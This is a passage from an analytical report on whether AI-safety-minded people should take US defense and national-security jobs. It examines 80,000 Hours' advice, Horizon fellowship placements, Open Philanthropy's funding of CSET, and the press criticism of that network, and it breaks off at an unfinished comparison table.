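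Critics on the EA Forum raised similar objections to the AI company listings on 80,000 Hours' job board. One complained that the board advertised jobs in IT support, product management and prompt engineering, and that applicants could click through to the employer without reading 80,000 Hours' warnings. 80,000 Hours replied that working at these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers. But it removed the prompt engineering job and a software job that turned out to look closer to capabilities work, and it added links to its review of AI companies in the employers' descriptions. It later limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

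The dispute reached defense work in February 2026, when Nick asked 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI altogether over its Pentagon deal. One participant in that discussion suggested a notice telling readers why 80,000 Hours still listed jobs there. The notice would also warn that the company had repeatedly proved untrustworthy, and that it is exhausting to disagree with an employer without being able to speak openly. A similar warning would suit a Pentagon listing equally well.

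80,000 Hours' guide to government jobs comes closest to a policy on defense employers when it says it hasn't recommended many Defense Department roles, but it does not say which roles met its standard or why. The rule about endorsing roles and not organizations implies that a job isn't excluded just because the employer works in defense. However, a reader who sees no Pentagon testing job on the board can't tell whether staff rejected it or never came across it.

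The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another careers nonprofit. It applied the label "Direct high impact on an important cause" to both the testing job at Fort Belvoir and a job leading national-security partnerships for a company called Security Level 5. The board disclosed that an AI model wrote the description of the Fort Belvoir job. Neither the label nor the description explains why the job would have a high impact, so applicants would have to work that out themselves.

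### Reading the advertisements

JAIC's opening for an *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning Strategy and Policy Technical Expert* dates from before the CDAO absorbed the JAIC. The expert would help write policy on AI safety and testing, contribute to the secretary of defense's guidance on ethics and standards, and advise senior leaders on controversial questions.

As described, this job is very close to what 80,000 Hours hopes its readers will do. But the JAIC wanted the policies to help the Defense Department adopt AI, so an expert who repeatedly recommended delay would have worked against the purpose of the job. It also preferred candidates with executive-level industry experience, which few people starting on this path would have had.

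In 2026 the CDAO advertises differently, with an emphasis on deployment. *Build with us* seeks "builders who care about shipped capability, not policy decks". In *Chief AI Architect*, "the only measure of success is deployed capability in the hands of users". By that measure, an architect who held a system back for three months of testing would be failing until it shipped.

Even so, the chief architect would have more direct power than most policy staff. The job includes making critical technical decisions, building the infrastructure that trains and runs models, and leading engineers who work alongside military users. An architect could have the engineers build every system to keep a record of its outputs and let operators undo a bad update. The kind of work counts against this job, but its closeness to decisions counts in its favor, and 80,000 Hours has no rule for deciding which should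 matter more.

Companies hire for deployment too. OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead* keeps the company's work for the CDAO on schedule, and the job requires at least ten years of relevant experience. The duties include holding progress reviews with the CDAO, spotting delivery risks early and removing obstacles. A failed safety test is a delivery risk, so the person in this job would hear about it early and would be under pressure to treat it as a scheduling problem.

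The Fort Belvoir tester, by contrast, would explain her findings to engineers and senior leaders, according to the *Opportunities Board*, which gives her a regular way to tell decision-makers about a fault. The listing leaves out whether a failed test can stop a system from entering service, which is probably the most important thing to ask at the interview. It would also be useful to ask how often leaders have overruled the testers in the past year, and whether the testers report to the manager who has to meet the delivery date.

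In the same month, the *Opportunities Board* listed a civilian alternative for a specialist in offensive hacking at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The job involved testing the most advanced AI models against realistic cyber threats and paid between $121,785 and $187,093. The results support national-security assessments, but the specialist would not certify weapons. 80,000 Hours asks people to look for nearby alternatives like this before accepting a more harmful job. Someone who could get both jobs would need a specific reason to choose the Pentagon, such as wanting to test the military's own systems.

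Job advertisements that promise influence deserve some suspicion. Tucker (2026) reported in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* that the Pentagon planned to bring in young technologists for two years as a "War Force" and promised them access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". The CDAO shows a poster for the program on the same page as its remark about policy decks. A recruit could ask which policy meetings previous recruits attended, though nobody could answer that yet for a new program.

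Titles and organization charts can also mislead applicants about who influences decisions. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the offices with formal duties under a presidential order and a presidential memorandum on AI. The order gives no role to the National Security Council, which career advisers have recommended as a place to work since 2017, and news reports suggested that the council's cyber staff were not central to drafting it. Neither document gives Vice President Vance's office a formal task, yet in April 2026 he joined the Treasury secretary in questioning the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models. An applicant who wants to be close to decisions should therefore find out whom officials consulted on the last few important ones.

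### Seniority and the freedom to leave

80,000 Hours expects most junior staff at AI companies to have little effect, good or bad, and tells them to think mainly about what they will learn. A junior defense employee could reason the same way. 80,000 Hours also discourages people from starting low in the civil service, except those with a lot of relevant experience elsewhere, who can enter at a higher level.

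A job's direct effects matter more for a senior recruit, who can do more good and more damage, and whose reputation lends more legitimacy to whatever the office does. The same procurement job might therefore be acceptable for a 24-year-old who wants to learn how the Pentagon buys software but a mistake for a well-known researcher.

Learning on the job also has a risk, because people pick up attitudes along with skills. Some experts warned 80,000 Hours that people joining an AI company should assume the environment will affect them. They might come to think safety is less important just because their colleagues think so. 80,000 Hours advises against these jobs for people who are more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, and for people who couldn't afford to quit. It suggests saving enough to live on for six to twelve months and spending time with people who share one's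 concerns about AI.

That last precaution is harder to follow in national security. According to a summary of the November 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, there may be nobody else in the office who is there primarily because of AI safety, and many of these jobs limit personal expression. An employee with a clearance can still see friends in AI safety, but she can't ask them whether her classified project is a mistake.

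80,000 Hours suggests several options for employees who object, from internal complaints to whistleblowing and resignation. It thinks colleagues listen much more to criticism from high performers, so it advises employees to spend nearly all of their time doing the job well. This advice suits a tester, because finding faults is both her job and her reason for taking it. It suits a deployment engineer badly, because she earns credibility by fielding systems quickly. By the time anyone listens to her, she may have done much of the harm she wanted to prevent.

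An engineer in a defense job shouldn't plan to secretly slow the work. 80,000 Hours' article on working in US AI policy advises officials to be thoughtful and honest, and warns that scheming of any kind can do harm. 80,000 Hours does cite Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept output low and protected 1,200 of his Jewish workers, but as an extreme case in an emergency. If the engineer thinks a system is unsafe, she should say so, and if her superiors field it anyway, she has to decide whether to stay.

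### Joining the military

In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed several Defense Department offices that may have significant influence over AI policy, but it advised against joining the military as a way into AI policy work. It explained that recruits have many ranks to climb, compete with many others for each promotion, and at first spend all their time on work unrelated to AI.

The time it takes to gain rank strengthens this reasoning. An officer usually needs about four years to reach O-3, the rank of captain in the Army or lieutenant in the Navy. Someone commissioned at the end of 2026 would get there around the end of 2030, and many staff at AI companies expect AI to take over AI research before then.

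A further reason, which 80,000 Hours doesn't give, is that service members can't simply resign. A civilian engineer who comes to believe that her office is making war more likely can leave within weeks, but an officer normally has to complete an agreed period of service and must obey lawful orders until then. Military service is therefore a poor choice for anyone who treats readiness to quit as a safeguard.

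The advice is different for people who have already served. 80,000 Hours considers military experience valuable for later government jobs, especially in national security. It rates the military route as more competitive for graduates of elite academies such as West Point and for officers at O-3 or above. A captain with five years in an intelligence unit usually already has a clearance and knows how commanders use a new tool, which a policy graduate would take a long time to learn.

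The advice against enlisting seems to have met little disagreement on the EA Forum, but the military could weaken the case for that advice by changing how its careers work. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that each service create an AI career track for uniformed and civilian staff, so that specialists can move between posts without falling behind in promotion. It also proposes a reserve of AI experts, chartered by Congress, whose members would go through security clearance in advance. With these changes, a recruit might work on AI from the start, and a reservist could do so while keeping a civilian job. The changes would do less to make leaving the military easier.

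### Advice for people who aren't American

Advisers mostly point foreign readers to alternatives, because the core jobs require US citizenship. The 2023 article by 80,000 Hours suggests working on AI in universities or think tanks, joining the British civil service, or specializing in China and AI. It still encourages people who might become American citizens to consider US policy, though dual citizenship can make a security clearance harder to get.

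80,000 Hours warns that green card holders will find it even harder to get the jobs in Congress that are open to them. It refers foreign nationals to a separate guide on Horizon's careers website.

This advice doesn't settle whether British or German readers should work for their own defense ministries. The British civil service includes Ministry of Defence staff, so the 2023 suggestion covers the ministry without discussing it. The same questions about testing, deployment and the freedom to object would apply there. An official in a smaller ministry may have more say, but the ministry probably has less effect on what the leading AI companies build.

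Some foreigners may also be uneasy about the American jobs even if they are eligible. The 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours lists being comfortable with serving US interests in particular as a requirement. Someone who wants to reduce AI risk for everyone could accept that if she thinks American caution helps other countries too, though her employer probably won't share that reason.

### A worked example

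A simple formula can show how these criteria combine. The formula and all its numbers are an illustration and not any adviser's estimates:

net effect = *pI* + *cD* − *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the person influences an important decision, and *I* is how much good that influence would do. The direct effect of her work is *D*, which is negative if the work does harm, and *c* is the share of that work that wouldn't otherwise happen. The legitimacy harm is *L*. Both jobs below have *I* = 100 and *L* = 1.

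| | Deployment engineer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of influence (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share that wouldn't otherwise happen (*c*) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Direct effect (*D*) | −10 | 4 |
| Net effect | 2 − 3 − 1 = **−2** | 5 + 2 − 1 = **6** |

The evaluator's job looks better. It still scores 1 if she never influences a major decision, because her tests do some good by themselves. The engineer's job is worth taking only if her influence makes up for the harm her work does.

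Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Deployment engineer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −2 | 6 |
| Chance of influence doubles | 0 | 11 |
| Influence does half as much good (*I* = 50) | −3 | 3.5 |
| The person is famous (*L* = 8) | −9 | −1 |
| The tests mislead officials (evaluator's *D* = −4) | −2 | 2 |

The evaluator's score becomes negative if she is famous, which fits the advice that a well-known researcher should be more careful than a junior one. Misleading tests lower her score by 4 points, but it stays positive only because of her 5% chance of influence, without which it would be −3.

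The engineer breaks even when her chance of influence is *p* = (*L* − *cD*) / *I*, which is 0.04. At that point the good only equals the harm, and 80,000 Hours' test for harmful jobs requires more. Her harms add up to 4, so benefits two to five times as large would require a chance of influence between 8% and 20%, and benefits ten times as large would require 40%. Benefits a hundred times as large are impossible in this example, since they would require a chance of 400%.

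A senior post raises both the chance of influence and the direct harm. A chief architect with a 10% chance of influence would score 6, the same as the evaluator, if nothing else changed. But a chief architect also fields far more systems than an ordinary engineer. If that made the direct effect three times as bad, at −30, the score would fall to 0.

Whether a defense job is useful or harmful for the ordinary engineer depends on whether her chance of influence is 2%, 4% or 8%, and nobody can measure that well. To distinguish 2% from 4% with the usual statistical confidence, someone would have to follow roughly 400 to 500 similar engineers long enough to see who influenced anything. That is at least twice the 200 people whom 80,000 Hours once hoped would enter the federal government to work on AI.

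## What have funders paid for, and what became of the people they placed?

Horizon has placed just over 80 fellows since 2022, only some of them in defense jobs. That is too few to measure how often such jobs change a decision. But the funders published many of their grants, and Horizon reports what its fellows do afterward, so outsiders can check at least part of what the money achieved.

### Most of the money went to a think tank

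Open Philanthropy's biggest grant in this area paid people to advise the government from outside it. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, the think tank Helen Toner helped to found. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant and was later Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, announced it that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019).

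Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the funder supported the center. Open Philanthropy agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS, that national-security policymakers often focus too much on technological superiority. More advanced weapons don't prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than any one part. His example was World War I, which he saw as a result of how countries had adapted to new technology. With AI, Open Philanthropy worried about arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons. It thought chasing superiority alone could make these dangers much worse, and it wanted officials to have advisers who took them seriously.

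CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defense and intelligence about him, agreeing not to name them. The founding team also included a former senior CIA officer and a former cyber planner from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. So at first, CSET did more to bring national-security people into AI policy than to send AI safety people into national security. But it also aimed to prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs.

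Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about the grant. It thought useful advice might not yet be possible because people understood the risks of advanced AI so poorly. It worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI and security that the government would regulate too early, which it thought could do harm. The grant depended so heavily on Matheny that Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

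He left for the White House in 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET, which suggests that it had come to trust the institution as well as him. Around that time, CSET reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. These figures measure CSET's size and output, not its effect on officials' decisions.

The table lists the main grants with published amounts. The figures for 2019 to 2022 come from the funders' own pages, including those of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Good Ventures pages are *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* and *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The RAND figures come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and the 2023 figure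 for Horizon comes from the Washington Examiner.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Starting the think tank |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, especially for work on security and AI |
| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.9 million | Training fellows and placing them in AI or biosecurity policy |
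| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | Support from Good Ventures |

These grants total about $132 million. CSET received 77% of the money, while the fellowship and Horizon together received 11%. None of the stated purposes specifically mentions jobs at the Defense Department. The list is incomplete, since Open Philanthropy also made several grants to CNAS, but it shows that Open Philanthropy paid far more for outside advice on security than for government positions.

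RAND does a lot of research for the Pentagon, but these two grants were for other subjects. Matheny had become RAND's chief executive by then and could decide how to spend both grants. A RAND spokesman told Politico that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing the institution's findings.

One of the CNAS grants, in 2020, supported Paul Scharre's work. He had worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. His career is a good example of an official below the top ranks shaping a rule on military AI, but he did so years before the grant.

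The January 2026 order for an "AI-first" military reflects the kind of thinking that Open Philanthropy had hoped to change. Seven years of well-funded advice had not persuaded the Pentagon's leaders. But one order from a new administration doesn't prove that CSET failed, because nobody knows what officials would have believed without it.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Fellowship began as the Technology Policy Fellowship at Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder, told Politico that Horizon's founders ran it as consultants until they could set up their own organization and pay the fellows directly. He said Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even in that period. According to Good Ventures, the money for 2022 went to individual fellows and to some of the organizations that hosted them.

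Applicants for Horizon's 2027 fellowship answer written questions, give references, sit for interviews and do a short paid work test, according to Horizon's call for fellows, which Binghamton University reprinted. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026. Training runs from January to March and covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. Fellows can keep their jobs while they train.

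Fellows look for a host in April and May. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon says that nearly all fellows find a host and that most receive more than one offer. Fellows usually start in the summer.

Horizon pays its fellows, and their hosts supervise the work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or a federal agency. A mid-level fellow earns $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. At those rates, a class of 35 would cost about $5.4 million a year, not counting Horizon's own staff and training.

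An office that gets a free fellow may gain an extra person, so her counterfactual effect could be larger than a regular employee's. But an office that accepts free help hasn't shown that it wants her advice. A Pentagon manager with no budget for an AI specialist might gladly take one for a year and still leave her out of the meetings where colleagues decide what to buy.

Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, where they stay for six months. A new graduate therefore can't use the fellowship to go straight into the Defense Department.

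The wait for a security clearance is another obstacle. Someone who matches with a Pentagon office in May and needs a clearance could easily still be waiting for it when the job is due to start. Unless the office can give her unclassified work, she might lose much of a one-year term. Somebody who already has a clearance would be much more useful. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which aims to get experienced people into executive branch offices as soon as possible.

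### How many went to the Defense Department?

Horizon has for years named the Defense Department among its fellows' placements, including in *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* and in a call that Rutgers published in 2026, but neither call gives the number of fellows placed there. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* also listed the department when Horizon was about a year old. A count would require checking each fellow on Horizon's public list.

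In early 2026, Horizon Institute for Public Service reported in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and it announced another 35 for that year. Most work on AI or biotechnology. The Defense Department's fellows are therefore only part of a small group, and some of them may work on biosecurity and have little to do with AI.

The 2027 call mentions DARPA as a past placement. A fellow there might help choose which research to fund, which is very different from buying software for a combat command. A count of "defense placements" would not distinguish between the two.

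The Washington Examiner counted Horizon fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Advisers worry that AI safety will become one party's issue, but by this count Horizon has at least placed people with both.

The call lists the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Senate Commerce Committee and other hosts, but not the armed services or intelligence committees. Fellows have still worked for members of those committees. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had a Horizon fellow working on AI in 2023, for example. His office didn't answer Politico's requests for comment, so it isn't clear whether that fellow worked on military questions.

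### What Horizon's guides tell readers about defense

80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) counts more than 100 guides on Horizon's careers website and links to a list of the ones it recommends. Many readers probably hear from 80,000 Hours that government might suit them, then learn from Horizon how the Pentagon works.

Horizon Institute for Public Service publishes outlines of the narrated versions. The Defense Department guide runs for about 39 minutes. It covers AI policy for nearly seven minutes and biosecurity for more than eight, then explains the secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the military departments, the combatant commands and the budget. The last five and a half minutes are about working at the department.

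Horizon's guide to the president's executive offices has a section called "Why (not) work at EOP?", with two and a half minutes on advantages and four on disadvantages. The Defense Department guide has no section with a similar title, though Horizon may mention drawbacks when it discusses working there. Going by the outlines, Horizon mostly explains the Pentagon and leaves readers to judge it. The shorter guides to the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council have no such section either. None of the 20 guides at the top of the series covers an intelligence agency.

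This fits what Horizon told the Washington Examiner, that it doesn't take policy positions, so it would be odd for it to warn readers away from a Pentagon office because of what that office does. Horizon knows the offices well but doesn't rank them by their effect on AI risk. Readers have to combine its information with career judgments from 80,000 Hours, which has published little about particular defense offices.

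The Horizon Institute for Public Service is more willing to judge how people do policy work. In an interview in its newsletter, *Launchpad*, Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, recalled a 2018 lunch at OpenAI where an engineer asked why everyone acted as if policy was so complicated. Zwetsloot asked what should happen if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. The engineer asked whether the United States and China could just sign a contract requiring a country that accidentally sank an aircraft carrier to pay $5 billion, so that everyone could move on.

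Neil Chilson, a former software engineer and chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. In an interview with Zwetsloot, he said engineers often expect laws to work like code. He believed that support from an organization like Horizon reduces this problem, because newcomers learn how enforcers and courts change what a law does. He also said that engineers who were optimistic or neutral about technology mostly stayed in industry, while the pessimists went into policy.

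Chilson's point is a useful caution for people who enter defense because of AI risk. They are probably more worried than the average engineer, so colleagues may discount their warnings. They may also overestimate what a well-written rule can do once thousands of officers have to apply it.

Some of the newsletter's advice suits unclassified offices much better than the Pentagon. Jarom Gordon of Horizon told summer interns to save copies of their best work and write down what they contributed. At the end of his own congressional internship, in which he had not seen classified material, he forwarded samples to his personal email. An intern who forwarded a classified memo that way would be breaking the law. Gordon also recommended writing one or two excellent samples to show employers, but an analyst in a secure office would have to write them at home using public information.

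### What Horizon's 90% figure measures

Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni have moved to full-time jobs in policy and government after the fellowship. It lists the Defense Department among their employers in its 2027 call and in a 2026 version on the job site Rise. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reported earlier that 100% of the people who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's job advertisement uses the looser phrase "a large majority". The figures probably differ because the number of alumni has grown and each source counts slightly different jobs.

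The figure is good evidence that host offices and similar employers want to keep these people, and it suggests that few fellows hated the work enough to go back to industry. These are the main things to know for someone who wants a career in Washington.

The figure for Horizon doesn't show how many of its alumni would have ended up in policy anyway. Suppose Horizon has 60 alumni and 55 of them stayed in policy. The fellowship made the difference for only 10 people if 45 of the 60 would have found policy jobs without it, and for 35 if 20 would have. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and Horizon picks the strongest applicants, so the true number could be well below 55. Horizon could estimate it by following the finalists it narrowly turned down, who are probably very similar to the people it accepted. Founders Pledge's figure has the same weakness because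 it has no comparison group either.

All policy jobs also count equally toward the 90%. Alumni count as successes whether they persuade the Pentagon to retest updated models, help it buy drones faster, work on vaccines, or leave government for a think tank. Horizon doesn't claim otherwise, since its stated aim is to give the government people who understand technology. But 80,000 Hours and some of Horizon's donors hope that this will reduce the risk from AI, and the figure doesn't measure whether it does.

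### Has a fellow changed a defense decision?

Horizon's calls and the two press investigations don't identify a Pentagon decision that a fellow changed. They do include a few cases about AI and security elsewhere in Washington, mostly concerning exports of advanced chips.

In Horizon's profiles of its fellows, the Washington Examiner found two who had worked on export controls. One worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where her work included "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls. He studied whether export controls could reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles don't show that the policies would have been different without them.

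The case closest to defense involves Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defense authorization act. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also written letters with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, but the office didn't respond. Whatever the fellow's role, the bill is mostly about trade, and a provision in one chamber's version isn't yet law.

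Matheny made a bigger claim for RAND, telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important White House action expected the following week, according to the Examiner. Neither the export controls nor the White House action was a Pentagon decision. Matheny was in a good position to know, having recently worked in the White House, but he was also the head of RAND, talking to his own staff about its success. "Informed" can mean anything from supplying the central idea to sending a paper that somebody read.

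Secrecy makes it hard to say more about what fellows accomplished. Suppose a fellow in a Pentagon office convinces her superiors not to connect a language model to a system that assigns targets. If the model, the system and her advice are all classified, she could say publicly only that she advised on AI policy. Horizon's list of accomplishments would then include the export-control work but omit her much more important contribution.

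Ordinary discretion has a similar effect in offices with no secrets, because staff in Washington are supposed to let their bosses take the credit. A spokesman for Senator Martin Heinrich told Politico that the senator decides his own policy and that the fellow always works under senior staff. Senator Richard Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with a plan to license AI companies.

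So the lack of a public case in defense is only weak evidence that fellows have had no effect there, and it is no evidence that they have had one. Some harms would be just as hard to find, such as a fellow making an unreliable system work well enough for a commander to trust it.

Funders could learn more than the public can. They might hire an evaluator with a security clearance to ask former supervisors which decisions a fellow affected, and publish only the totals. Supervisors may be too polite to be accurate, but they would know what was discussed in meetings. Asking about harmful or useless placements would matter as much as asking about successes.

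### Politico's investigation and the replies

On October 13, 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows worked for three senators who were leading on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Current and former fellows were also at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments. The article described the work of several congressional fellows but not the work of those at the Defense Department.

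In Politico's coverage, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also thought that licensing, which some people in the network favored, would protect the biggest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern about catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

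The other complaint was about money. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

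Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, doesn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices and has fellows who disagree about extinction. He hoped the government would one day have enough experts of its own to make such programs unnecessary. Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated the funder or its grantees. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

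Politico found a document that complicates the reply about screening. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, which suggests that the earliest recruitment leaned toward the funder's concerns. It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon had removed the language from its page by the time of the article. A source close to Horizon later told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views. Some had published essays criticizing the apocalyptic arguments.

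The Politico article also described an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the White House. In April 2023 he sent a licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. RAND's spokesman said that the proposal wasn't final and that Alstott had made clear it wasn't a RAND report.

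In Fortune's newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) went further than Politico, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is too strong for the fellowships, since much of Politico's information about them came from Horizon's website, which listed fellows and their offices, and from Open Philanthropy's own pages. The word fits Alstott's email better. Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows beyond the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

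Horizon now has many donors, but outsiders still can't trace all the money. According to tax data compiled by Grantable, it received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which can pass on gifts without revealing who made them. The filing lists the purpose of the larger grant only as "health."

If someone takes a defense job through a funded fellowship, a reporter may one day ask who paid her salary. Opponents could attack a testing rule she drafted because of her funder, even if the rule is good. A regular civil servant on a government salary wouldn't have that problem. Fellows can reduce it by telling colleagues about the funding on the first day and staying out of decisions that affect companies in which the funder has a stake.

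### Where the money is going in 2026

Horizon's 2026 class of 35 is its largest so far, and its 2027 call adds a senior level for people with 12 or more years of experience, who will lead projects and advise senior officials. The senior level matters for defense because the Pentagon has many senior people, and they rarely take direction on policy from someone in their twenties.

Horizon's remote, part-time Career Accelerator gives participants mentors, training and help with applications. They can also receive grants of up to $100,000 each, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. A Defense Department engineer who wanted to move into AI policy could take part without first giving up a salary. In August 2026, Horizon was due to hold a three-day workshop on AI innovation and security in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation,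 a right-of-center think tank.

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind is looking for founders, continuing the approach the funder took with CSET in 2019. An independent organization can hire foreigners, publish its findings and criticize the Pentagon without asking permission. It can test the commercial models that the military buys, but it can't see what happens when a commander connects one to classified data. To learn that, it would need to work with someone in the Pentagon who has a clearance and a reason to listen.

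## Why did the advice change between 2024 and 2026?

In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed eight AI-focused career paths, none of which was national security. By late November, the organization had published a career review on national security. The documents from the months in between show smaller changes, not all in the same direction, rather than a single change of mind.

### The 2024 ranking and the 2025 guide

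In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths, ahead of technical safety research, which had been first. The first reason in its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) was that many experts had become more excited about "technical AI governance", the use of technical expertise to inform and shape policy. One example is working out how an inspector could check a model before its release.

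The change mattered most to technical readers, because a year earlier the organization had told people with a strong computer science PhD to consider safety research first. The new ranking did not necessarily favor defense jobs, since governance also includes jobs at think tanks, companies and civilian regulators. But the reason for the new ranking applies well to the Pentagon's test and evaluation jobs, which the 2023 guide had left out.

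In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced its decision to focus on the risks of artificial general intelligence. In its forum post *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*, the organization called the decision "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It said people might disagree, for example because they have different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive.

80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide to American institutions was much more encouraging about defense. It gave five ways to find an influential workplace: build career capital, start from the most important issues, look for powerful institutions, prepare for policy windows and consider personal fit. It suggested judging an institution's power by whether it controls money or rules directly, or can reliably influence the institutions that do.

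The Defense Department funds and deploys autonomous weapons, which is the 80,000 Hours guide's first example of a formal power. The guide's conclusion names "federal departments like Commerce and Defense" among the especially promising options. The guide also lists the intelligence community among the five best federal departments for AI policy, although 80,000 Hours admitted that this was cheating a bit, since the community is a network of agencies.

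None of this guide's five ways to choose a workplace involves asking whether a job there could make things worse. That probably explains much of how it differs from what 80,000 Hours published next. A department's control of weapons and money lets it do a lot of harm as well as a lot of good.

### The June 2026 warning

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had a career review, *AI policy in the US government*, which rated the path "Recommended". 80,000 Hours argued that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of one, and gave the opioid epidemic as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which kept rising through 2022. Rules for military AI could become outdated in the same way. For instance, a Pentagon rule written for chatbots might not cover agents that act on a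 military network without a person approving each step.

The review listed five parts of the executive branch as especially relevant to AI policy: Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the intelligence community. Only the entry for Defense included a warning that the potential for harm was significant, along with the remark that "we haven't recommended many DoD roles".

The same review warned about the Defense Department, but it linked to the November 2025 guide for more on where to work, and that guide called the department especially promising. Both statements can be true, because such a large department can contain a few excellent jobs and many that 80,000 Hours wouldn't recommend. But neither page explained this, so a reader could easily have come away with the impression given by whichever page she read last.

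By October, 80,000 Hours had added a paragraph about security clearances. It warned that current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that have legalized it, generally disqualifies applicants, and it linked to a clearance guide on Horizon's careers website. The sentence about Defense stayed the same, so 80,000 Hours was giving readers more practical help with getting cleared jobs while keeping its reservations about most of those at the Pentagon.

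### Is the November 2026 review a reversal?

The new review is called *AI safety in national security*. 80,000 Hours wrote in its summary that some of the most consequential, and potentially most dangerous, uses of AI are in this field. It gave autonomous weapons, cyber capabilities and intelligence analysis that feeds decisions about the use of force as examples. The summary covers both defense and intelligence, and it differs from the June review in several ways:

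| | *AI policy in the US government* (June) | *AI safety in national security* (November) |
|---|---|---|
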